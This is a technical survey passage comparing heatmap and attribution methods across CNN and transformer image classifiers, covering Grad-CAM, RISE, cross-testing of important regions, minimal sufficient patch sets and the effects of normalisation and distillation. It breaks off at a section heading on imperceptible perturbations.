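Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, explained why many methods that alter the backward pass fail. Ordinary backpropagation starts with a vector that selects one class score and multiplies it by one matrix per layer until it reaches the pixels. Some methods change these matrices to get cleaner heatmaps. Several rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the inputs layer by layer, keep only the positive contributions, so their matrices have no negative entries.

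Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which is a single column times a single row:

$$C \approx c\,\gamma^{T}, \qquad C v \approx c\,(\gamma^{T} v)$$

Here $v$ is the class direction and $c$ is a fixed pattern. The class affects only the number $\gamma^T v$, which makes the whole pattern brighter or dimmer. Software usually rescales heatmaps before displaying them, which removes this difference.

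In a small example, this happens within five layers. The two classes start with directions $(1,0)$ for goldfinch and $(0,1)$ for fire truck, and each layer's backward step doubles each entry and adds the other. One layer gives $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Five layers give $(122,121)$ and $(121,122)$, which differ by less than 1% in each entry. If each step subtracts the other entry instead, five layers give $(122,-121)$ and $(-121,122)$, which are nearly opposite. The negative entries keep the classes distinct because they allow contributions to cancel.

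Sixt and colleagues tested several methods that alter the backward pass, including guided backpropagation and LRP rules that favour positive contributions. Only DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image, remained properly sensitive to the later layers. The other methods' maps depended mainly on the early layers, which respond to edges and patches of colour. If VGG and ResNet agree under one of these other methods, they may share little more than edge filters.

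### The same methods on eight networks

A method that suits only one design requires a different experiment, which keeps the method fixed and changes the architecture. Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 methods on their eight networks. Six use gradients, two are Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, and two, attention rollout and AttnLRP (a version of LRP for transformers), require attention matrices. The other three, occlusion, LIME and RISE, treat the network as a black box. RISE shows the network thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score its masked copy receives.

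The eight networks were ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT, MobileViT and two sizes of EfficientViT. Swin-B limits attention to small windows, and EfficientViT replaces standard attention with a linear form that needs less computation. The table gives some of the results for the pointing game, scored here against a box around the object. Choosing a pixel at random scores about 0.61.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
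|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Input gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 0.64 | not applicable | not applicable |

To measure how well rankings transfer, Nishankar and colleagues ranked the explanation methods on each network and correlated the rankings for every pair of networks. The average correlation was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order on every network and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17. SmoothGrad had the highest average rank across the eight networks. Grad-CAM ranked first or tied for first on five of them but last on EfficientViT-B2.

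Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT is almost certainly due to the method. On the same network, the brightest pixel of the occlusion map falls in the box 88% of the time, so the output does depend on the object, even though Grad-CAM doesn't show it. Nishankar and colleagues trace the failure to EfficientViT's last feature grid, which is much flatter than Swin's because linear attention spreads information over the whole image. Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet and an EfficientViT would therefore highlight different places, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the two networks use different evidence.

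All eleven methods that work on both networks score lower on the ordinary ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, including occlusion, LIME and RISE. Those three don't use the network's gradients or attention, so a poor fit between gradients and attention can't explain their lower scores. The ViT may rely more on the object's surroundings. Or a small grey square may affect the ViT so little that the changes in its output are mostly noise, which would make its occlusion map unreliable too.

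Grad-CAM++ shows in detail how a formula can suit one design and break on another. Grad-CAM weights each channel by an average of gradients. Grad-CAM++ first gives every grid position its own weight:

$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{\partial^2 Y^c/(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2}{2\,\partial^2 Y^c/(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2 + \sum_{a,b}A_{ab}^k\,\partial^3 Y^c/(\partial A_{ij}^k)^3}$$

The Grad-CAM++ weight is stable when the class score is a weighted sum of averaged channels, as in a ResNet. In a ViT, the score passes through attention across all tokens, so the terms in the weight's denominator can cancel and make the weight very large. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much the map changes when the image changes slightly, using 100 photographs. On ViT-B/16, the median was 2.0 for Grad-CAM++, with a worst case of 523, and 0.24 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's result also depends on the software. Its average on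 ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main experiment and 0.27 in the second implementation, used for this comparison.

The benchmark is less informative about faithfulness. Its main faithfulness score measures how well the values in a map correlate with changes in the output when pixels are altered. Every method averaged between −0.07 and 0.09 on every network, while the scatter between images was above 0.2, so the score could not separate good methods from bad ones. A second faithfulness score separated them somewhat better but changed sign between networks. Grad-CAM scored 0.23 on ResNet-50 and −0.09 on MaxViT. The clear differences between methods are therefore in where the maps fall and how stable they are. A map that falls on the object reflects what the network uses only if the network uses the object. The networks also ranged from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so some of the differences between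 them may come from size.

An earlier comparison, *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023), found instead that most methods explain transformers better than CNNs. It scored methods by whether their maps respond properly when the image undergoes simple changes. The two results don't contradict each other, since a map can follow an image faithfully as it moves and still highlight the wrong part of it. But together they show that it isn't safe to claim in general that a method works better on CNNs.

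### Grad-CAM for one network, rollout for the other

Many comparisons change the explanation method along with the network. A 2022 study of art images, for example, compared Grad-CAM on a CNN with attention rollout on a transformer. Without further controls, such a comparison can't show whether the network or the method caused a difference between the heatmaps.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* starts from the same design but adds the missing controls. Its networks classify defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, using 172,950 labelled maps of 64×64 pixels. Three of them, a ResNet18 with added attention modules, a DenseNet121 and a small Swin transformer, get Grad-CAM. The fourth, a small ViT, gets rollout. The test of faithfulness is deletion, which removes the pixels from brightest to dimmest and tracks the probability $P$ of the predicted class:

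$$\text{deletion score} = \int_0^1 P(c \mid x \text{ without its top fraction } f)\,df$$

A low score means the probability fell quickly, so the map ranked the important pixels first. The first three columns of numbers below come from one training run of each network on the wafers. The last column comes from networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to spot defects in MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products.

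| Network and its usual method | Wafers, pixels set to zero | Wafers, pixels blurred | Wafers, RISE instead, set to zero | MVTec photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 | 0.770 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 | 0.509 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 | 0.413 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 | 0.671 |

The ViT looks far more explainable than the CNNs in the first column because its heatmaps came from rollout. Grad-CAM on the same ViT scored 0.492, about the same as removing pixels in random order (0.480). Grad-CAM was also about as good as random order on the two CNNs. When RISE replaced the usual methods, all four networks scored 0.13 or less, and the gap between the ViT and the CNNs nearly disappeared.

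In the same audit, the ResNet's Grad-CAM map was nearly the same blob in the upper left of every wafer, whatever the defect, while the DenseNet's blob was usually in a lower corner. The two CNNs' blobs were rarely even in the same quadrant, although both networks had a balanced accuracy of 90%. Measuring only the overlap would have suggested a strong disagreement between the architectures, but neither network's maps held any useful information about where the defects were. The coarse grid is probably part of the reason, since a network that shrinks its grid 32-fold, as ResNet and Swin do, has only 2×2 cells left for a 64-pixel image.

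The four networks' similar RISE scores show that RISE maps would be a much better starting point than the Grad-CAM maps for measuring overlap on these wafers. But similar RISE scores, like equal scores against human marks, are not evidence that the networks rely on the same pixels.

This doesn't make RISE a reliable way to compare networks on every dataset. Blurring pixels on the wafers instead of zeroing them removed the ViT's advantage and put the ResNet first, perhaps because a blurred defect is still partly visible. On the MVTec photographs, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM for all three networks that use Grad-CAM. The ViT's rollout maps had the worst deletion score there but the best overlap with the true defects (an IoU of 0.24, against 0.10 to 0.14 for the others). So a map can mark the right object and still be a poor guide to what the network used. The MVTec figures come from a single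 training run, so their exact order deserves little weight.

Swin is a transformer, but like ResNet it averages a final grid of features before classifying. On MVTec, Grad-CAM beat RISE for Swin, as it did for the CNNs. How well Grad-CAM suits a network may therefore depend less on whether the network uses convolution or attention than on how it turns the final grid into a class score.

### Shapes pasted onto textures

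Photographs don't come with a record of which pixels a network should use, so some researchers make images for which those pixels are known. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) pasted shapes onto textured backgrounds and trained networks to name the shape. In the balanced version, every shape appears equally often with every background and colour, so the background doesn't help identify the shape. In the imbalanced version, certain shapes tend to appear on certain backgrounds, so a network can score well by learning the texture.

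A CNN with about a million parameters and a ViT with about two million were each trained from five random seeds on 80% of 3,000 images. The table gives the share of the attribution that fell inside the shape.

| Method | CNN, balanced | CNN, imbalanced | ViT, balanced | ViT, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.944 | 0.522 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Gradient times input | 0.955 | 0.497 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
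| Integrated gradients | 0.949 | 0.531 | 0.675 | 0.491 |

On balanced images, about 95% of the CNN's attribution and about 70% of the ViT's fell inside the shape. Lee and colleagues suggest that the networks' designs explain the difference, because a ViT can attend to any patch while a CNN has to build up from neighbouring pixels. The gap could equally come from a flaw in the attribution methods.

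Some of the evidence suggests that the explanation methods affect the heatmaps. DeepLIFT and gradient times input give the ViT identical scores to three decimal places in both versions of the data, with identical spreads across seeds, but their scores differ on the CNN. Most likely DeepLIFT's special rules never took effect on the ViT, and the software fell back on the plain gradient. If so, the table has only two distinct methods for the ViT, not three, and both use the same gradients. The ViT's maps also respond less to a change in the network's behaviour. Moving from balanced to imbalanced images lowers the CNN's DeepLIFT share by 42 points and the ViT's by only 13, though the ViT's behaviour may have changed less.

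But the ViT may also have used the background. The shape is the right answer for the task, but a trained network may not have learned the task properly. Lee and colleagues know the mechanism in their tests on tables of numbers because they built those networks by hand, but they trained the image networks. On balanced images the ViT's accuracy was 82% and the CNN's 86%, with wide variation between seeds. A network that makes that many mistakes after seeing 2,400 training images may well have memorised some backgrounds. Attention also lets the background affect the output. Its mixing weights add up to one, so a background patch that attracts more weight leaves less for the shape, and changing that patch alters the output.

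The images make this easy to test by changing the texture behind the shape, leaving the shape in place, and recording how much the score changes. If the ViT's score barely changes, the 30% outside the shape is an error of the method. If it changes a lot, the maps were right and the ViT does use other patches. Until someone reports that result, the 95% and 70% figures can't count as evidence that the two designs use different features, or that gradient methods fail on transformers.

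### Must a patch's token describe its own patch?

Several ways of drawing a ViT's heatmap assume that the token at a grid position holds information about that position. For a ResNet there is some justification in the arithmetic. Its class score is a weighted sum of averaged channels, so it splits exactly into one contribution per grid cell:

$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} w_c^{T} A_{ij}$$

When a convolutional network computes a class score by summing the scores $w_c^T A_{ij}$ of all cells, training acts directly on each cell's score, although each cell also receives information from a wide area around it. The standard ViT has no such sum because its classifier uses only the class token.

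Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested the assumption by applying the ViT's classifier to each patch token as if it were the class token. This method, called patch decoding, gives every patch a score for the correct class. An image of a goldfinch counts as aligned if the patches on the bird have a higher average "goldfinch" score than the background patches, and as inverted if the background average is higher.

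They ran this on 25 public classifiers, using a large set of photographs with the objects outlined. For 19 of the classifiers, at least two thirds of the images were aligned. Four were strongly inverted. ViT-B/16 was aligned on 98% of images after ordinary training but on only 6% after training with sharpness-aware minimisation. This procedure favours solutions where small changes to the weights hardly raise the error. The two versions have the same architecture and similar accuracy, at 91% and 92%. DeiT, a ViT trained with a more data-efficient recipe, was aligned on 92% of images in its base size and 1% in its small size.

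The remaining two classifiers, both large versions of DINOv2, were aligned on 64% and 41% of images. Schaffer and colleagues call such networks unexplainable, but results can differ between kinds of images within one network. In the last layer of one of the two, photographs of animals showed no clear pattern, while photographs of other things were aligned.

To find out what determines the outcome, they trained small 12-layer ViTs on artificial images. Each image was 20×20 pixels of random noise with an 8×8 object at a random position. The object's pixels came from one of 10 or 20 random distributions, and the network had to name the distribution. They changed how much the object's pixels varied compared with the noise, along with other settings, and trained networks from three seeds for each of 66 configurations. Networks tended to be aligned when the object varied less than the background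 and inverted when it varied more. When the two varied by similar amounts, most showed no clear pattern. Even with the same training data, networks trained from different seeds were sometimes split between aligned and inverted.

Their theorem shows that nothing in the training objective need prevent this. It concerns a toy transformer with one attention step, and a simple construction shows how the result arises. Suppose each patch token $n$ carries a positive number $e_n$, its evidence for the class. The attention step adds $\alpha$ times the total $E = \sum_n e_n$ to every token, and the classifier divides by $\alpha$ and takes the logarithm. The class token starts with no evidence of its own, so $\alpha$ cancels in its score but not in the patch scores:

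$$S_{\text{class token}} = \log E, \qquad S_n = \log\!\left(E + \frac{e_n}{\alpha}\right)$$

Suppose an image has three patches, where the patch on the object has evidence 8 and the other two have evidence 1 each. The class token's score is $\log 10$ for every $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the object patch scores $\log 18$ and the others $\log 11$, so the map is aligned. With $\alpha = -1$, the object patch scores $\log 2$ and the others $\log 9$, so the map is inverted. With a very large $\alpha$, all three patches score nearly the same. These networks give the same output for every possible image, so measuring accuracy or loss could not distinguish them.

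Patch-decoding maps from two of these networks would mark opposite parts of the image, although the networks compute the same function from the same pixels. In a comparison between architectures, a difference like this would be entirely tool error. Occlusion, RISE and the input gradient would give the two networks identical maps, because those methods depend only on how the output changes with the pixels. Any map read off patch tokens also needs a seed baseline, since two ViTs that differ only in their seed could have reversed maps.

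The result may not apply to Grad-CAM, which multiplies token values by gradients and can correct a reversed sign. In the toy network, Grad-CAM applied to the tokens before the attention step gives the same map for every $\alpha$, because the class token's score depends on those tokens in the same way whatever the value of $\alpha$. Schaffer and colleagues tested only decoding without gradients, on both real and artificial networks. Running Grad-CAM on the inverted networks, such as the small DeiT and the sharpness-aware ViT-B/16, would show whether its maps still fall on the object.

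## Showing one network the regions another relies on

A researcher can show network B only the region that matters to network A and see how well B still recognises the image, instead of comparing two heatmaps. Kadir and colleagues did this without control masks. Mingqi Jiang, Saeed Khorram and Li Fuxin ran a much larger version in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (released in 2022 and published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024). They call the procedure cross-testing.

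### How cross-testing works

Jiang and colleagues compute network A's heatmap with iGOS++, which adjusts a mask until the marked pixels alone keep A's confidence high and removing them lowers it. The map has 28×28 cells, each covering 8×8 pixels of a 224×224-pixel image. They then take a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restore its sharp pixels in order of importance on A's map. At each step they record the probability network B gives to the class. The insertion score $s$ is the average of these probabilities from fully blurred to fully sharp.

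Some networks are more confident than others on any photograph, so they rescale the score using B's average confidence on the original photographs, $t$, and on fully blurred ones, $b$:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{s-b}{t-b}$$

If B averages 0.80 on sharp photographs and 0.05 on blurred ones, an insertion score of 0.65 becomes 0.8. Values can exceed 1 because a network is sometimes more confident when part of the picture is blurred.

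In one example, Jiang and colleagues used the map of Swin-T, a transformer, to hide part of a bakery photograph. Swin-T still gave "bakery" a probability of 83%, while a ResNet50 gave 48%, ConvNeXt-T 14% and VGG19 8%. The transformer DeiT-S gave 60%, and a version of it trained to imitate a CNN gave 89%, more than Swin-T itself.

The full experiment tested 19 networks on the first 5,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. Thirteen were standard designs, and six were altered versions of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T. The table gives the rescaled insertion scores for six of the 19 networks. Each row is a network that is given the partly blurred photographs, and each column is the network that supplied the heatmaps.

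| Shown to | VGG19's map | ResNet50's map | ConvNeXt-T's map | Swin-T's map | DeiT-S's map | Distilled DeiT-S's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.944 | 0.863 | 0.651 | 0.715 | 0.699 | 0.789 |
| ResNet50 | 0.880 | 0.926 | 0.719 | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.844 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.823 | 0.821 | 0.947 | 0.796 | 0.783 | 0.824 |
| Swin-T | 0.824 | 0.818 | 0.749 | 0.943 | 0.788 | 0.835 |
| DeiT-S | 0.853 | 0.854 | 0.789 | 0.848 | 1.008 | 0.946 |
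| Distilled DeiT-S | 0.852 | 0.873 | 0.798 | 0.850 | 0.890 | 0.995 |

VGG19 and ResNet50 do well on each other's regions. The worst result in this table, 0.651, comes from showing VGG19 the regions ConvNeXt-T relies on, although ConvNeXt-T does well on VGG19's regions, at 0.823. Jiang and colleagues infer that older CNNs use fewer features, and that these are probably a subset of what newer networks use.

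They then plotted all 19 networks on a plane, with similar scores close together. The plot has rough clusters of older CNNs, newer ResNets, ConvNeXts, ordinary transformers and distilled transformers. They conclude from the plot in one place that CNNs, transformers and ConvNeXt do not use the same visual features, and in another, more cautiously, that the families "still sometimes use different features". As further support, they averaged the predictions of a ConvNeXt, a Swin and a ResNet and reached 82.9% accuracy, against 82.1% for the best of the three. This is weak evidence, because averaging networks that differ only in their seed usually helps too.

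### How large is the difference between families?

The scores fit the cautious wording better. Swin-T scores higher on VGG19's regions (0.824) than on those of DeiT-S, another transformer (0.788). ConvNeXt-T also scores higher on VGG19's regions than on those of a ConvNeXt that differs only in its smaller filters (0.797).

Some networks, such as DeiT-S, score well on almost any regions, and others, such as VGG19, supply regions on which almost every network scores well. Both effects cancel in an average where each network appears equally often as supplier and receiver. For VGG19, ResNet50, Swin-T and DeiT-S, that average is 0.845 for pairs within a family and 0.786 for mixed pairs. Replacing the older CNNs with two ResNets trained on more heavily altered images changes the averages to 0.837 and 0.802. The family effect is therefore fairly small, and some of it probably comes from the older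 CNNs' training rather than from convolution.

Jiang and colleagues also measured a baseline for several designs by scoring networks on maps from networks of the same design with different seeds. Swin-T scored 0.869 on this baseline, with a standard deviation of 0.052, and 0.824 on VGG19's maps, which is within one standard deviation. The gap was clearer for DeiT-S, which scored 0.926 on the baseline and 0.853 on VGG19's maps.

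The evidence for a difference is stronger in the deletion test, which here blurs the top-ranked pixels first (lower scores are better). Swin-T scored 0.129 on its own maps and 0.161 on those of a Swin-T trained with a different seed, but 0.222 on DeiT-S's maps and 0.245 on VGG19's. So VGG19's maps are nearly as good as another Swin-T's at marking regions useful for recognising the object, but worse at identifying the pixels Swin-T needs.

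### When B can't cope with a masked picture

If network B fails when shown only the regions another network relies on, those regions may lack the features B uses, or B may handle damaged pictures badly whatever the regions contain. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which removing a random half of each image left DeiT-S with 70% accuracy and ResNet50 with 0.1%.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out 16×16-pixel patches of images and found that a ResNet-50's labels drifted towards "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "jigsaw puzzle". The network was responding to the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was gone, its wrong labels had little to do with the original object. With a ViT, researchers can instead leave out the tokens of the hidden patches. When the team did this, the ViT's label mostly stayed the same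 or changed to a related one.

Jain and colleagues also tested each network with patch rankings from the other. They used LIME to rank the patches, removed the top-ranked ones, and counted how often the predicted label changed. Each network was tested with four rankings: its own, one from the same architecture trained with another seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet, all four changed the label about equally often, so the test could not distinguish a good ranking from a random one. On the ViT, its own ranking changed the label most often, followed by the other seed's, while the ResNet's ranking and the random one had little effect.

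The evidence that the ResNet and the ViT use different regions is weaker than it looks, because LIME also works by hiding patches, so the ResNet's rankings had the same fault. When Jain and colleagues changed the colour of the hidden patches, the ResNet's top patches changed almost as much as random choices would. A poor ranking would fail on the ViT even if the two networks used the same features.

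Jiang and colleagues reduce the problem by blurring hidden pixels, which avoids adding sharp edges, and by rescaling the scores. The rescaling corrects for B's confidence on fully sharp and fully blurred pictures, but not for how B handles partly blurred ones.

They also repeated the experiment with hidden pixels set to zero. The overall grouping looked similar, but VGG19's score fell from 0.651 to 0.317 on ConvNeXt-T's regions and from 0.944 to 0.617 on its own. VGG19 can use the features in its own regions, so at least part of its poor performance on other networks' regions comes from the masking itself.

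Transformers can also give the right class a lower probability when the hidden pixels stay in the picture as grey. *What Pixels Are Enough?* searches for small masks that keep a network's output nearly unchanged. On ten photographs, ViT-S/16 gave the right class an average probability of 0.934 when blur filled the hidden area and 0.682 when grey did. For one spaniel, the probability fell from 0.93 with blur to 0.34 with grey.

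Training both networks on masked images would make failed transfers easier to interpret, although a retrained ResNet may no longer rely on the same features as the original. When Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half the patches removed at random, the ResNet became much better at keeping its labels on masked images, while the ViT's ability to do so hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues did not retrain their networks this way.

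### What a successful transfer shows

A transfer can succeed even when the two networks rely on different features. If A relies on the outline of a bird's beak and B on the feathers around it, the 8-pixel cells that A's map ranks first include some of the feathers, so B can still recognise the bird.

A high insertion score is also easy to get, because the score averages over every step, including the later ones, where most of the photograph is sharp and almost any order of pixels would do. Jiang and colleagues don't report the score for a random order or for a blob in the centre, so it is unclear how far a score of 0.8 exceeds what position alone would give. Because the score is an average of probabilities, 0.8 doesn't mean that two networks agree on 80% of images, or on less than 90% of them, as their appendix suggests.

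They repeated cross-testing with Score-CAM, which weights each feature map by how much the class score rises when that map is used to mask the image. The grouping was again similar, except that one distilled network became an outlier. But all seven other networks scored higher on VGG19's Score-CAM maps than on their own. DeiT-S, for example, scored 0.758 on VGG19's maps and 0.664 on its own. VGG19's features shouldn't be a better guide to what DeiT-S uses than DeiT-S's own features, so Score-CAM probably draws better maps for VGG19, and a good map of the object helps any network. With iGOS++, each network did best on its own maps, so differences in map quality are less of a problem there, but they could still explain part of the advantage of VGG19's regions.

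### The smallest sets of patches that suffice

Cross-testing uses one heatmap per image, though a network may be able to recognise a bird in several ways. Jiang and colleagues' other method looks for many of them. It divides the image $I$ into a 7×7 grid and searches for sets of patches $N$ that preserve at least 90% of the network's confidence in its predicted class $c$ when blur replaces everything else:

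$$f_c(N) \ge 0.9\, f_c(I)$$

The set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within it passes the same threshold. There are too many combinations of 49 patches to try them all, so they use a beam search, which keeps the five most promising at each stage. They then remove patches from each minimal set one at a time and count the subsets, or "sub-explanations", that preserve a given share of the confidence, such as 50%.

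The counts distinguish two ways of combining evidence. A *compositional* network adds up evidence from many patches, so losing one lowers its confidence only somewhat. A *disjunctive* network needs only a few patches, as long as they form one of several sufficient combinations. The invented figures below show how much of its full confidence each kind of network might keep on a photograph of a bird.

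| Patches left visible | Compositional network | Disjunctive network |
|---|---|---|
| Beak, eye, wing and tail | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Any three of these | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Beak and eye, or wing and tail | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Any other two | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Any one | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The compositional network has one minimal set, containing all four patches. Ten of its subsets keep at least half the confidence, four with three patches and six with two. The disjunctive network has two minimal sets, beak with eye and wing with tail, and no smaller subset of either keeps half the confidence. Both networks can recognise the bird when something covers its tail, the compositional one because the other three patches keep at least half the confidence, and the disjunctive one because beak with eye is enough.

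Here are the averages per image for some of the real networks:

| Network | Minimal sets found | Patches per set | Subsets keeping at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 (newer training) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| Distilled DeiT-S | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
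| LeViT-256 (distilled) | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

Judged by the number of subsets, ConvNeXt-T and the ordinary transformers are compositional, while the other CNNs and the distilled transformers are disjunctive. The result held when Jiang and colleagues trained several designs with three random seeds each. Swin-T averaged 6,349 subsets and a modern ResNet50 averaged 214, a gap far larger than the variation between seeds.

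The averages exaggerate the difference on a typical photograph. A set of eight patches has only 254 non-empty proper subsets, so nine such sets would have at most about 2,300, far fewer than Swin-T's 7,268. A minority of images with much larger sets probably accounts for most of the average. Jiang and colleagues note that on many images all the networks use similar patches.

The fill affects these results too. With zeros instead of blur, Swin-T's count drops from 7,268 to 1,374 and ResNet50's from 297 to 234. Swin-T's count is still higher, but by a factor of about six instead of 24. The order by set size reverses, with Swin-T needing 7.0 patches and ResNet50 needing 7.7. The claim that transformers combine evidence more gradually therefore holds with either fill, but the claim that they need more patches holds only with blur.

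### Normalisation and distillation

ConvNeXt-T is a CNN, yet its subset count is close to a transformer's, so attention can't be the reason for compositional behaviour. Jiang and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time to find the cause. Reducing the area each layer draws on cut the counts of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T by about 40%. Changing the normalisation had a larger effect.

Normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network to keep them in a workable range. Batch normalisation, common in older CNNs, rescales each channel separately, using its average and spread over a batch of images. Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, rescales across the channels of a single image, and group normalisation does the same within groups of channels. Replacing layer with batch normalisation cut the count by 78% in both the small-filter ConvNeXt (from 3,090 to 673) and the small-window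 Swin (from 4,276 to 943), and each network lost only half a point of accuracy. Replacing it with group normalisation raised the counts.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few very active channels dominate the class score, so hiding the patch that drives one of them lowers that score more. Their plots of channel activity fit this explanation, but they did not test it by reducing the activity of those channels.

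The regions a network uses depend little on its normalisation. In cross-testing, the Swin with batch normalisation stays in the transformer cluster. That network and the same Swin with layer normalisation score about 0.85 on each other's regions. Two networks can therefore use much the same content but combine it differently.

Distillation trains a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, in this case a CNN. It reduces DeiT-S's count from 2,408 to 468 with little change to the architecture. It also makes DeiT-S's regions more useful to CNNs, raising VGG19's score on them from 0.699 to 0.789 and ResNet50's by almost as much. About half of this gain may be general, since Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T also score 0.04 to 0.05 higher with the distilled version. Even so, what a transformer learns from can change its position in these comparisons about as much as its architecture does.

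### Newer networks

No one seems to have repeated the full cross-test on networks from 2025 or 2026. Nishankar and colleagues tested whether explanation methods transfer between architectures, not whether the regions do. Two other studies each cover part of the experiment.

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, looked for minimal sets of pixels for 15 networks, including ConvNeXt-V2 and EVA, a transformer with up to a billion parameters. They object that Jiang and colleagues' search uses a fixed grid, which forces each set to include unnecessary pixels, and a threshold relative to the original confidence, which can accept a set that no longer gives the original label. For example, if a network is 40% confident in "goldfinch" on the original image, a set that gives "goldfinch" 36% passes, even if another class now scores 50%.

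The tool ReX covers parts of the image with a constant value, finds which combinations of visible parts keep the network's top label, and divides those parts further. It then ranks the pixels by how much they contribute to the label and restores them, highest first, until the network gives that label again. The restored pixels are guaranteed to produce the label, but the network's confidence in it can be very low.

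The pixel sets covered 5 to 8% of the image for ConvNeXt-V2 and EVA, 10 to 16% for ViT, 13 to 14% for ResNet152 and 23 to 25% for the Inception networks. ConvNeXt-V2, a CNN, was therefore closest in set size to EVA, a transformer. ConvNeXt-V2 and ViT, another transformer, also had the highest average overlap in location of any two architectures, with a Dice score of 0.30. These networks also differ in size and pretraining data, so the study can't separate those effects from the effect of architecture. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, but such sets could equally come from a network that copes well with mostly blank pictures. Kelly and colleagues did not show one network's pixels to another.

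*What Pixels Are Enough?* (July 2026) found that, for a given class, the masks of ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny had an average IoU of only 0.13, while repeated searches on the same trained network gave about 0.6. The repeats don't measure how much masks vary between networks trained from different seeds. The paper takes the low overlap to mean that the two architectures rely on different evidence.

Its appendix makes that conclusion doubtful. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, that each network assigns to the class when only 10% of the pixels remain.

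| Shown to | Its own mask | The other network's mask | Random scattered pixels | Box in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 67.7 | 53.6 | 43.9 | 17.4 |
| ViT-S/16 | 58.8 | 60.3 | 51.6 | 13.5 |

ViT-S/16 does slightly better when shown the pixels ConvNeXt-Tiny relies on than when shown its own. ConvNeXt-Tiny also does better with ViT-S/16's pixels than with random ones, but the improvement is about 40% of what it gets from its own pixels. The centre box does badly, so position alone doesn't explain why the swapped pixels work. Random pixels probably do well because scattered points preserve a rough version of the whole picture. The results vary widely between images, and one pair of networks can't represent all CNNs and transformers.

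Two networks' masks can overlap little and still transfer well because a photograph often contains more than enough evidence for its label. The search is for the smallest sufficient mask, so in a picture of a basket of strawberries it tends to keep one or a few and hide the rest. If the ViT's mask keeps a strawberry on the left and the ConvNeXt's keeps one on the right, the masks don't overlap, though either network could recognise either strawberry.

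## Image changes made for one network and tested on another

Counterfactual edits test feature agreement more directly than blurring or blacking out pixels, because they can add evidence to a photograph instead of only removing it. Suppose an edit made for network A gives a sparrow a goldfinch's red face, and A's label changes to "goldfinch". If network B relies on the same red face, its goldfinch score should rise too. The test needs no heatmap from either network, though its result can depend on how the edit is produced.

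### What transfer measures in a linear network

The arithmetic is easiest when the networks only compute weighted sums. Suppose three numbers describe a bird: how red its face is, how yellow its wing is and how pointed its beak is. To compute a goldfinch score, network A weights these numbers by $A = (3, 0, 4)$ and network B weights them by $B = (3, 4, 0)$. Both networks use the face, but only A uses the beak and only B uses the wing.

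Both weight vectors have length 5. The edit of length 1 that raises A's score the most is a step in A's own direction, which is $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$. It raises the two scores by

$$\frac{A\cdot A}{\lVert A\rVert} = \frac{25}{5} = 5, \qquad \frac{B\cdot A}{\lVert A\rVert} = \frac{9}{5} = 1.8$$

A's edit raises B's score by 1.8, all of it from the redder face (0.6 × 3), because B gives the beak no weight. An edit of the same length made for B would raise B's score by 5, so A's edit achieves 0.36 of the possible increase. That fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors.

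The edit changes B's label if "goldfinch" trails "sparrow" by 1.5 in B, but not if it trails by 2. Doubling the edit raises B's score by 3.6 and changes the label in both cases. A success rate therefore depends on the size of the edit and how close B already was to switching labels, as well as on what the two networks share.

For a deep network, the input gradient takes the place of a linear model's weights. A 224×224 color image has 150,528 color values, and the gradient has one entry for each. Changes to these values that are individually too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

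### Perturbations too faint to see

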